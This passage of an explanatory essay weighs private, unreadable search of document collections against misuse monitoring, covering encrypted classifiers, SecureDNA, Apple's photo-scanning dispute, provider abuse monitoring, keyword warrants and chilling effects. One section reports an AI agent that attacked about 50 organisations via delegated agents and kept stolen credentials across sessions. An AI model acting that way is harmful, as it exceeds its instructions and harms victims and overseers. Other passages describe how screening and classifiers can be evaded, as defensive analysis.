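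3. The client uses random challenges to prove that these numbers satisfy the classifier's equations. A false number would almost certainly fail the test.
4. The client also proves that the same question is inside the encrypted query.
5. The server checks the proofs and answers the query.

Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A verifier can check the result with about three million, by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of 1,000 numbers. Many proof systems use a similar shortcut.

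The client has the harder job, because it must commit to millions of intermediate numbers and prove that they are consistent. zkGPT, a system published in 2025, took just under 25 seconds to produce a proof for GPT-2, a small language model with about as many parameters as some embedding models. Another system, zkLLM, needed up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. The private search of the medical library takes about a second on 19 cores, so even the GPT-2 proof would account for most of the wait, and a phone would take longer to produce it.

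Step 4 requires more computation when the encrypted query contains an embedding, because the client must prove that it ran both the classifier and the embedding model correctly, and on the same text. Otherwise an attacker could give the classifier a question about gardening and encrypt the embedding of a question about nerve agents.

Simple zero-knowledge proofs are in everyday use. Google Wallet introduced them in 2025 so that people can prove they are old enough for a service without showing their date of birth. Proofs about neural networks are much less mature. They also can't fix a bad classifier, and since the client needs a copy of the classifier to make the proof, an attacker can still search for a wording that passes.

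### An encrypted classifier that releases one bit

The owner can keep its classifier secret by running it on the encrypted question. The simplest classifier multiplies each of the embedding's 768 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, which is no more work than scoring one passage. Comparing the total with a threshold is slower, but the server does it only once. The result is an encrypted bit *b*, which is 1 if the classifier flags the question and 0 otherwise.

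Only the client has the key to decrypt *b*, so if the owner asked for the result, an attacker could always reply "0". There are two ways around this.

One option is to make the search fail. The server multiplies *b* by a large random number and adds the product to its encrypted reply, so the client gets the normal reply if *b* is 0 and nonsense if *b* is 1. The owner never learns that the classifier flagged the question, and this works without the client's cooperation.

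The other method lets the owner learn the result. The server picks two random numbers, say 5,821 for "accepted" and 9,034 for "flagged" (real systems would use much longer ones). It computes 5,821 + *b* × 3,213 under encryption and sends the encrypted number to the client, which decrypts it and sends it back. The client sees only one of the two numbers, so it can't tell which result that number stands for or guess the other number. If the client doesn't reply, the owner can refuse to continue.

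Both methods work only if the server uses the same encrypted embedding for the check and the search. They also don't cover someone who already knows a record number and skips the search.

The owner controls what the bit means. It could replace a classifier for nerve agents with one for HIV, and a patient's client would reveal the answer without either the client or the patient detecting the swap. A patient who asks about the same drug every night is especially exposed, because the owner could use a different classifier each time, and 24 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of 8.8 million passages. To prevent this, the owner would have to let outsiders inspect the classifier, publicly commit to that version and prove that every query was checked with it.

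Even if the bit were computed honestly, the owner would still face a difficult decision. In the base-rate example, encrypted checks could produce the same list of about 113 accounts, but the owner would have no query text to help it tell the attackers from the virologists. It could ask those users either to explain their work or to use the readable channel.

The parts of such a system exist, but no large search service is publicly known to use one. Larger classifiers would be more accurate but, like Bel-0, slow under encryption.

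### Screening DNA orders without reading them

SecureDNA, a free service run by a Swiss foundation, shows that private screening can work for a narrower task. Companies that make DNA to order use the service to check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus or toxin gene. Customers want to keep their orders secret because the orders may contain valuable inventions. The list of hazards is also sensitive, because an attacker could use it to choose what to make.

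SecureDNA works as follows:

1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces. An order of 3,000 letters, for example, has 2,971 pieces of 30 letters.
2. The software disguises each piece in the same way as a Privacy Pass client disguises its serial number.
3. Several key servers each apply their own part of a secret key. None of them sees the piece or has the whole key.
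4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a fingerprint of each piece. It sends the fingerprints to a database server.
5. The database contains fingerprints of known hazards and many of their variants, made with the same key. If any match, the server tells the company, which can stop the order or check whether the customer has permission.

Fingerprints made without a secret key would be unsafe. Anyone who obtained the database could compute the fingerprints of every known virus and see which were on the list. The database operator could do the same with customers' orders.

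The database operator learns when a fingerprint matches and can recognise the same fingerprint if it arrives again, but learns little else about the order. In a 2024 paper, Carsten Baum and colleagues describe testing SecureDNA on 67 million letters of DNA from companies in the United States, Europe and China. This makes it far more mature than private checks on search queries.

Checking for a known hazard is easier than judging intent. A piece of smallpox DNA is dangerous whoever orders it, and a lab that needs it can get a certificate. Developers can also test the list of hazards against real orders and count the false alarms. But no check of a question alone can tell whether a poison-control nurse or a poisoner asked it.

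Screening against a list can still miss things. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, split up and disguised, from 38 DNA companies, and 36 filled the orders. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft used AI to redesign known toxins, and screening software often failed to recognise them. Updated software caught most of the redesigned versions, but not all.

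SecureDNA also has an advantage that a PIR service lacks. The DNA company runs the checking software and has to read the order to make the DNA, so it knows that the software checked the right sequence, and it can refuse to ship the product. In PIR, the user being checked would run the client, and the corpus owner would deliver the document without knowing what it was.

A corpus owner could still use the method for searches by exact key, such as a chemical structure or a DNA sequence. Meta's link check in Messenger uses a similar disguised lookup. The method is harder to apply to questions in ordinary language, because people can ask for the same thing in many ways.

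### The dispute over Apple's photo scanning

In August 2021, Apple proposed checking photos on users' iPhones for known images of child sexual abuse. The dispute that followed is the best guide to how people might react to checks on private queries.

Apple designed the system to check only photos being uploaded to iCloud. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo, compare it with a disguised list in a way that hid the result from the phone, and upload the photo with an encrypted voucher. Apple could open the vouchers only if about 30 photos in an account matched. An employee would then review the matches and report real cases to the US clearing house for such images. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

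Critics objected most strongly that governments could force Apple to add other images, such as political posters. Apple replied that it would refuse, and that it would include only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. The two-country rule would have made secret additions harder, but a promise to refuse is weak protection against a law that requires additions. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer had built a similar system at Princeton and warned publicly that it could be repurposed for censorship.

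Critics also doubted that the fingerprints were reliable. Within two weeks of the announcement, a programmer had extracted the fingerprinting software from an iPhone, and others soon made pairs of unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint, which someone could have sent to an innocent person. Apple answered that a second, secret fingerprint and the human review would catch these cases. That is a reasonable reply about false accusations, but it doesn't help when an abuser alters a picture until its fingerprint changes.

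Another objection was that a person's own device shouldn't search for evidence against them. Apple's defenders pointed out that many companies already scanned everything on their servers and could see all the photos there, whereas Apple would have learned nothing about an account below the threshold. In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, published in October 2021, 14 security researchers answered that only a policy decision limited the scan to uploads, and that once the software was on every phone, a small change could extend the scan to everything stored there.

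Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, disagreed. In 2022, they argued that designers could make such scanning safe in many situations, for example by having several child-protection groups vouch for the list. Apple, which had paused its plan in September 2021, abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning for one kind of content could enable mass surveillance.

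A check on search questions would be harder to defend than Apple's system in one respect. Apple's system looked for copies of known images, and outsiders could have compared the lists. A classifier that judges whether a question is suspicious has no such list, and it would make many more mistakes. But a corpus owner would check only questions sent to its own service, which users can avoid more easily than the software on their phone. The objections are much weaker if the client only warns the user and never reports anything.

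### Automated review at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a system that looks for misuse across many requests, and both systems are for organisations that use their models. OpenAI's doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

OpenAI's developer documentation describes two forms of Private Safety Processing (PSP). Under ZDR with PSP, the customer sets up its own storage for the text, and OpenAI's software analyses the text automatically. Under Private Retention with PSP, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires such review. OpenAI can move a customer to Private Retention with PSP for a particular model, with written notice.

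When the software finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can investigate in its own systems and choose to share text with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

Anthropic offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) as an alternative to the 30-day retention rule. The customer keeps prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as the use of stolen login details or attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons. Anthropic sends the flags directly to the customer, and Anthropic employees don't have to review anything. Customers asked for this because strict rules often limit who may see legal or medical material, and their own staff already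 have clearance.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the result as a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or responses. Security teams can load it into the software they use to track other threats. The system looks for both AI agents that exceed their instructions and people who misuse agents. It looks across sessions because attacks can span them. In one operation that Anthropic had documented, an AI agent attacked about 50 organisations by delegating tasks to other agents, and kept stolen login details from one session to the next.

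| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who runs the automated analysis | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on services they manage |
| Where alerts go | To the customer, with the category and severity to OpenAI | To the customer |
| Who can review the text | The customer | The customer |
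| Status in late 2026 | An option for approved business customers | Public beta since November |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches have moved closer together. In August 2026, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quoted Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, as saying that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate cases itself, while OpenAI wanted customers to hold the cases and the provider to hold only the alerts. A week later, Anthropic announced EFS, which also leaves investigation to the customer.

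That creates a gap when the customer is the attacker. Under EFS, the operator of the banned life-science platform might have received the warnings about its own activity. OpenAI's system covers this case better because OpenAI learns the category and severity and can act on them, but its staff must decide what to do without reading the text.

Customers also have to trust that the software does only what the provider describes. Gogia considers verifying this the hard part, since security companies have long worked with signals derived from data instead of the data itself. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, proposes encryption, TEEs and attestation to let outsiders check how a provider handles data. Tetali lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Each new version of the software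 needs a new inspection, but a provider may need to respond to a new kind of attack within hours.

Neither system fully covers retrieval. OpenAI's documentation does not list the company's embedding service or hosted vector stores as eligible for Private Retention with PSP. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, data that passes through the connector for outside tools follows the company's standard retention rules even under EFS. EFS does cover passages that the client retrieves itself and includes in its request as search results. A company could therefore use PIR to fetch passages from an outside library and still have EFS monitor what its employees do with them.

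### Why PIR leaves these systems nothing to read

PSP and EFS hide text from people, but the provider's automated systems still need access to the decrypted text, even when the customer holds the encryption keys. The model also has to read each prompt to answer it, so a readable copy exists before anyone stores it. A PIR server never has a readable copy, so even if it stored every query for 30 days in the customer's cloud account, the analysis would find only random-looking numbers.

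Gogia points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record of past activity. A PIR server can log when each message arrived, but it has no information about the questions to record.

The closest equivalent would move the log to the client. When a hospital searches the medical library through PIR, the client on each work computer could also save the query to the hospital's storage. The library's safety software would analyse it there and report only a category and a severity. This might work where the hospital manages the computers and wants to detect stolen accounts or dishonest employees.

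The library would still have to trust the hospital's log. With EFS, the provider receives the prompt directly, but a PIR client could log a question about hay fever while searching for a nerve agent. To rule this out, the client would need to prove that the logged question matches the encrypted one, which again requires slow proofs about neural networks. For an individual at home, the same arrangement would amount to client-side scanning.

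The owner could avoid these problems by running both the search and the safety software inside a TEE, but the TEE would then replace PIR. The software could read every query, look for patterns across an account and release only alerts.

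## Which corpora should be served this way

None of these substitutes fully replaces a readable query log, so a corpus owner has to decide whether it can do without one. The argument for doing without one is based largely on what has happened to other companies' logs.

### Leaks, break-ins and insiders

In August 2006, AOL put three months of its customers' web searches online for researchers. The files contained 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006). AOL had replaced account names with numbers, but all queries from the same account had the same number.

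*AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quotes the New York Times on user 4417749, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people named Arnold, and for homes sold in a local subdivision. Reporters used these searches to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. She often looked up her friends' illnesses, so anyone who used the log to guess at her health would probably have guessed wrong. AOL withdrew the files, but other people had already copied them.

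Microsoft accidentally left Bing search logs on a server with no password, which researchers at the security website WizCase found in September 2020. The logs included search terms and some users' approximate locations. Employees can also abuse their access. In 2022, a US jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, in a case about staff who looked up the kingdom's critics in Twitter's records.

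Deleting logs quickly reduces these risks without any cryptography. Internet News' *AOL Leaked Search Queries* describes the search engine Ixquick, which deleted users' network addresses within 48 hours and overwrote its old logs. But users had to trust the company to do this, as with zero data retention, whereas PIR leaves no readable queries to leak or steal.

### Warrants for everyone who searched a term

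Police usually identify a suspect and then ask a judge for permission to search that person's property. A keyword warrant works the other way round: police start with a search term and ask who typed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes how Google responds:

1. Google's staff write a query that matches the warrant, such as "123 Main Street", and run it against billions of search records.
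2. They collect the matches, which may include longer searches such as "condos at 123 Main Street".
3. They remove the account details and give police the searches, with times and approximate locations.
4. Police pick out the relevant searches, and Google identifies the users, sometimes only after a second warrant.

These warrants can solve crimes when other methods have failed. After a man abducted and raped a woman in Pennsylvania, police had no DNA match and no eyewitness, Criminal Legal News reports. They suspected the attacker had researched her online, and obtained a warrant for records of searches for her name or address in the week before the attack. According to TechSpot, the records showed that John Kurtz had searched for the address twice, hours before the attack. DNA from a cigarette Kurtz threw away matched the evidence, and he confessed to this assault and four others.

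Police have also used the method to investigate bombings in Texas and the assassination of a Brazilian politician, according to Fortune (2026). Fine Day Radio's *Courts Debate Privacy as Police Use Google Searches to Catch Criminals* reports that Google doesn't count these warrants separately, so nobody outside the company knows how common they are.

US courts haven't settled whether the Constitution protects search terms. In 2023, Colorado's Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence from a keyword warrant in a case about an arson that killed five people. Gizmodo reports that the vote was 5–2 and that the court found police had acted in good faith. In the Kurtz case, three of Pennsylvania's seven justices found no constitutional protection for search terms. A fourth was inclined to agree but saw no need to decide, so there was no majority (Kerr, 2025, *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in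 Google Search Terms?*).

In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carry out a constitutional "search" when they get a phone's location history from Google. The court didn't decide whether the warrant in that case was valid, and the Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain whether the ruling extends to keywords. Google is now fighting a keyword warrant in a Las Vegas homicide case (Aldrete, 2026, *Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"*).

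The equivalent for a medical library would be an order to name every account that retrieved leaflets on abortion pills. If the library used PIR, it could name every account that had searched but could not tell what each had retrieved. Google made a similar choice in 2023, when it announced that it would move users' location histories from its servers to their devices, which could make it impossible for Google to hand them over.

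Private litigants may want logs too. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* (2026) warns that they can obtain data through ordinary civil discovery if the Constitution doesn't protect it, and that records of people's questions to AI tools are an obvious target. In November 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for a copyright lawsuit in which the users had no part.

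### What librarians promise

Since 1939, the American Library Association has asked librarians to keep readers' private information confidential, and nearly every US state now protects library records by law. The ACLU (2024) filed a brief on librarians' behalf in the Kurtz case, arguing that courts must protect search histories.

Booksellers have made the same argument. In 2000, police in Colorado found a methamphetamine lab, two books on making the drug, and an empty envelope from a Denver bookshop, the Tattered Cover. They wanted the shop's records to prove who had bought the books. In 2002, the court that later allowed the keyword warrant ruled for the shop. The customer's lawyer said afterwards that the envelope had held a book about Japanese writing.

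However, this tradition only partly supports PIR. A librarian who keeps a reader's secret still knows it and can reveal it in an emergency, and most state laws let courts order disclosure. PIR removes both exceptions. It is closer to the practice of libraries that erase a loan record as soon as the reader returns the book.

### Whether people read less when someone is watching

Monitoring would do more harm if it stopped people from looking things up than if it only embarrassed a few people. That embarrassment might be acceptable for the sake of safety.

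The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, took 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as "dirty bomb", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The main analysis fits a line with a break in it:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since + error,

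where "after" is 0 before the revelations and 1 afterwards. β₂ measures the sudden change and β₃ the change in the trend.

Views immediately fell by 995,085, about a third of May's total. Two wars in Gaza distorted the figures by sending huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the drop was 24%, and views, which had been rising by about 41,000 a month, began falling by about 26,000 a month.

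English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views that June, so Penney attributes only about 10 percentage points of the drop to the topics themselves. Even this may be too high, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, and some of that interest would have faded anyway.

Other estimates are smaller. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the revelations, and found a drop of about 5% for privacy-sensitive terms. There is also evidence about data collection by companies. After Google began combining its data on each user across its services in March 2012, searches for sensitive terms were 3–7% lower for a month or two than the trend in ordinary terms would predict, and health terms fell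 the most.

Self-reported evidence is less clear. Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, cites a 2007 survey in which 89.1% of Muslim Americans reported no change in their online behaviour. In Penney's survey of 415 people, respondents rated their likelihood of avoiding these topics under government monitoring at an average of 2.62 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint.

An effect of 5% is therefore plausible, at least for a while. Suppose a fifth of the million daily queries in the base-rate example concern sensitive subjects. A 5% drop in those would mean about 10,000 unasked questions a day, in an example with ten malicious queries a day. Most of the unasked questions would matter little, but some would be like the patient's question about St John's wort. None of the studies tested whether people ask more once a service can't read their queries. People would first have to know about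 the protection and believe in it.

### What investigators would lose

If Google had used PIR, police in the Kurtz case would have had no search records to examine, and a man who had assaulted at least five women might still be free. Search records can also clear people, for example by showing that a suspect was looking up something innocent at home at the time of a crime.

But Kurtz had looked up a private address on a general search engine, and few document collections would receive a query like that. The closest equivalents are archives of property records, court files or local news, where a stalker might look for someone's home. Police can also find searches on a suspect's device or in the model host's records, but both require them to have a suspect first, and in the Kurtz case they had none.

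An owner that uses PIR also can't start reading one suspect's future queries without giving that user different client software, and the suspect may notice the change. If the owner instead built a hidden switch into everyone's client, every user would have to trust the owner not to use it, and an outsider who found it could use it too.

### What the law requires of an owner that can't read queries

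As of late 2026, neither US nor EU law generally requires a corpus owner to be able to read its users' queries. Most duties to report or act apply only to what a company knows about.

US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse once they know about it, but expressly doesn't require them to look for it. A warrant or subpoena can compel a company to hand over the records it has. Phone companies must be able to carry out wiretaps, but they don't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless they supplied the encryption and hold the key. The wiretap rule doesn't normally cover corpus owners, and they never hold a PIR client's key.

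It's less clear whether a court could order an owner to write weaker software for one suspect. The FBI sought a similar order against Apple in 2016, to get into a dead attacker's iPhone, but withdrew the request after finding another way in.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store. It does require companies that host users' content to alert the authorities if they become aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A library that serves only its own documents may fall outside this reporting requirement, and under PIR it would rarely become aware of such a crime.

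European privacy law gives some support for PIR. As De Faveri and colleagues note, the General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. It also requires companies to build data protection into their systems, taking cost into account. The regulation doesn't require PIR, but an owner that keeps years of health queries needs a reason. Abuse monitoring can be one, if the owner can show that it needs the data.

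### Whether not knowing protects the owner

US courts have rarely held publishers responsible for what readers do with a book. Two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms sued its publisher, and a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 1991.

A publisher's knowledge and intent can change the result. In 1997, another appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that a contract killer had followed. For the purposes of that ruling, the publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. In 2023, the Supreme Court held that Twitter wasn't liable for a terrorist attack merely because it knew that terrorists used its service.

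These cases suggest that an owner with no knowledge of individual queries is fairly safe, possibly safer than one that kept a log and overlooked a warning in it. But US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The usual test is whether someone believed a fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An owner that adopts PIR to protect patients is unlikely to meet that test, but one that adopts it a week after learning of a bomb-maker among its users might.

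Some specialised rules are harder to reconcile with PIR. For example, if a collection contains technology that the US restricts from export, the owner may have to record who received what. The owner could treat every user as having received the whole collection and admit only people entitled to all of it.

### Four questions for a corpus owner

An owner can weigh these arguments for its own corpus by asking:

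- How sensitive are the queries?
- How dangerous are the records?
- Can people get the records elsewhere without anyone observing them?
- Does another party still monitor the user?

The answer to the third question can be enough to decide whether to serve a corpus this way, because monitoring a search service does little against attackers who can download the documents. The table applies all four questions to typical corpora.

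| Corpus | Sensitive queries | Dangerous records | Available elsewhere unobserved | Another monitor | Use PIR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | Some | Few | Yes | Makes little difference | Yes |
| Medical or legal library | Many | Few | Mostly | Often the model host | Yes |
| Licensed research archive | Many, for businesses | Few | Partly | Often the employer or model host | Yes, if symmetric |
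| Published software flaws | Many | Some | Yes | Makes little difference | Yes |
| Unpublished software flaws | Many | Many | No | Unreliable | No |
| Hazardous biology protocols | Some | Many, some extremely | Disputed | Unreliable | No |

**Encyclopaedia.** Anyone can download the text of English Wikipedia, which is roughly 25 gigabytes compressed, so PIR would remove almost no protection against misuse. Penney's results suggest that readers avoid some articles. Downloading the text may be simpler than PIR on a laptop, but PIR is more useful on a phone.

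Medical and legal libraries are the strongest case for PIR. A lawyer's searches can reveal a client's defence, and a woman in a state that bans abortion may need to look up both the medicine and the law. De Faveri and colleagues consider fully encrypted search practical only for extremely sensitive uses, such as military ones, because of its cost. But the medical library in the earlier estimate could probably afford it, at about a tenth of a cent per question. The library could leave the few passages that would help a poisoner out of the privately searched collection and offer them separately to pharmacists.

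**Licensed research archive.** A drug company's searches can show a competitor what the company is working on. The publisher mostly worries about copying, which it can limit through accounts and quotas. In 2010, the archive JSTOR noticed from the volume of downloads that someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was copying articles in bulk, and PIR would leave that volume visible. Symmetric search by meaning is a harder problem because of the resources it requires, which may push the publisher towards a design that reveals topics.

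**Software-vulnerability database.** A company that looks up a flaw may reveal that its own systems have it, so defenders have good reason to hide their queries. The US government's National Vulnerability Database is free to download, so its operators would lose little useful evidence by using PIR. But the owner of a private collection of flaws that nobody has fixed should know who reads what, because an attacker can't get the collection elsewhere and a single record may be enough to break into thousands of companies. Its users have the same need for secrecy, so a well-run TEE with narrow alerts may be a better choice than PIR.

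**Hazardous biology protocols.** The owner should keep the most dangerous protocols on a channel where it can read queries, because one successful misuse could kill a very large number of people and the legitimate users are few enough to vet. Those users' searches may reveal unpublished research, but they already work under supervision in other ways. Most biology papers don't belong in this group, and putting all of virology there would expose the queries of thousands of researchers for little benefit.

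### How much retrieval logs add

For the encyclopaedia, the answer hardly depends on how well monitoring works. For the biology collection it depends heavily on one unknown: how many attackers a retrieval log would stop that the model host would miss. A rough estimate is

*N* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *a*) × *s*,

where *N* is the number of attackers, *m* is the share that model hosts would stop anyway, *a* is the share of the rest who could get the documents elsewhere, and *s* is the share of those remaining whom the owner would stop in time.

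Suppose a biology collection attracts ten attackers, *a* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5. If model hosts stop 90% of the attackers, keeping the log would stop another 0.4 attackers, compared with another 2.8 if hosts stop only 30%. For the encyclopaedia, *a* is close to 1, so the number stopped by logging is close to zero whatever the other values are.

Nobody has published a good estimate of *m*. The model companies' published cases cover only the attackers they caught, and none of those cases depended on a query to a document corpus. *m* falls as more people run capable models on their own computers. Keyword warrants show that search logs can catch criminals, but in the Kurtz and Colorado cases the crime had already happened. Searching logs after a crime is valuable for solving a rape or an arson, but much less so for preventing an engineered epidemic.

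The value of *a* is also disputed. Much of the relevant biology is already in journals, but a searchable collection could save an attacker months of work by gathering scattered steps. Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much written instructions help someone without laboratory experience. If the instructions help little, both the log and the secrecy of the protocols matter less.

A corpus owner and a model host could measure part of the abuse detection that would be lost under PIR. For a few months, both could screen the activity of the same consenting users and count the serious cases that only the owner found. Real attackers are rare and unlikely to consent, so testers would also need to plant realistic malicious searches, including some from people running their own models. The owner would have to do this before switching to PIR, because afterwards it couldn't read the queries.

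Until someone runs such a test, owners have to choose based on which mistake would be worse. A single leak of an unnecessary query log could permanently expose a medical library's patients. But if the owner of a collection of dangerous protocols can't read queries that should have been monitored, they may discover the misuse only after an attack.
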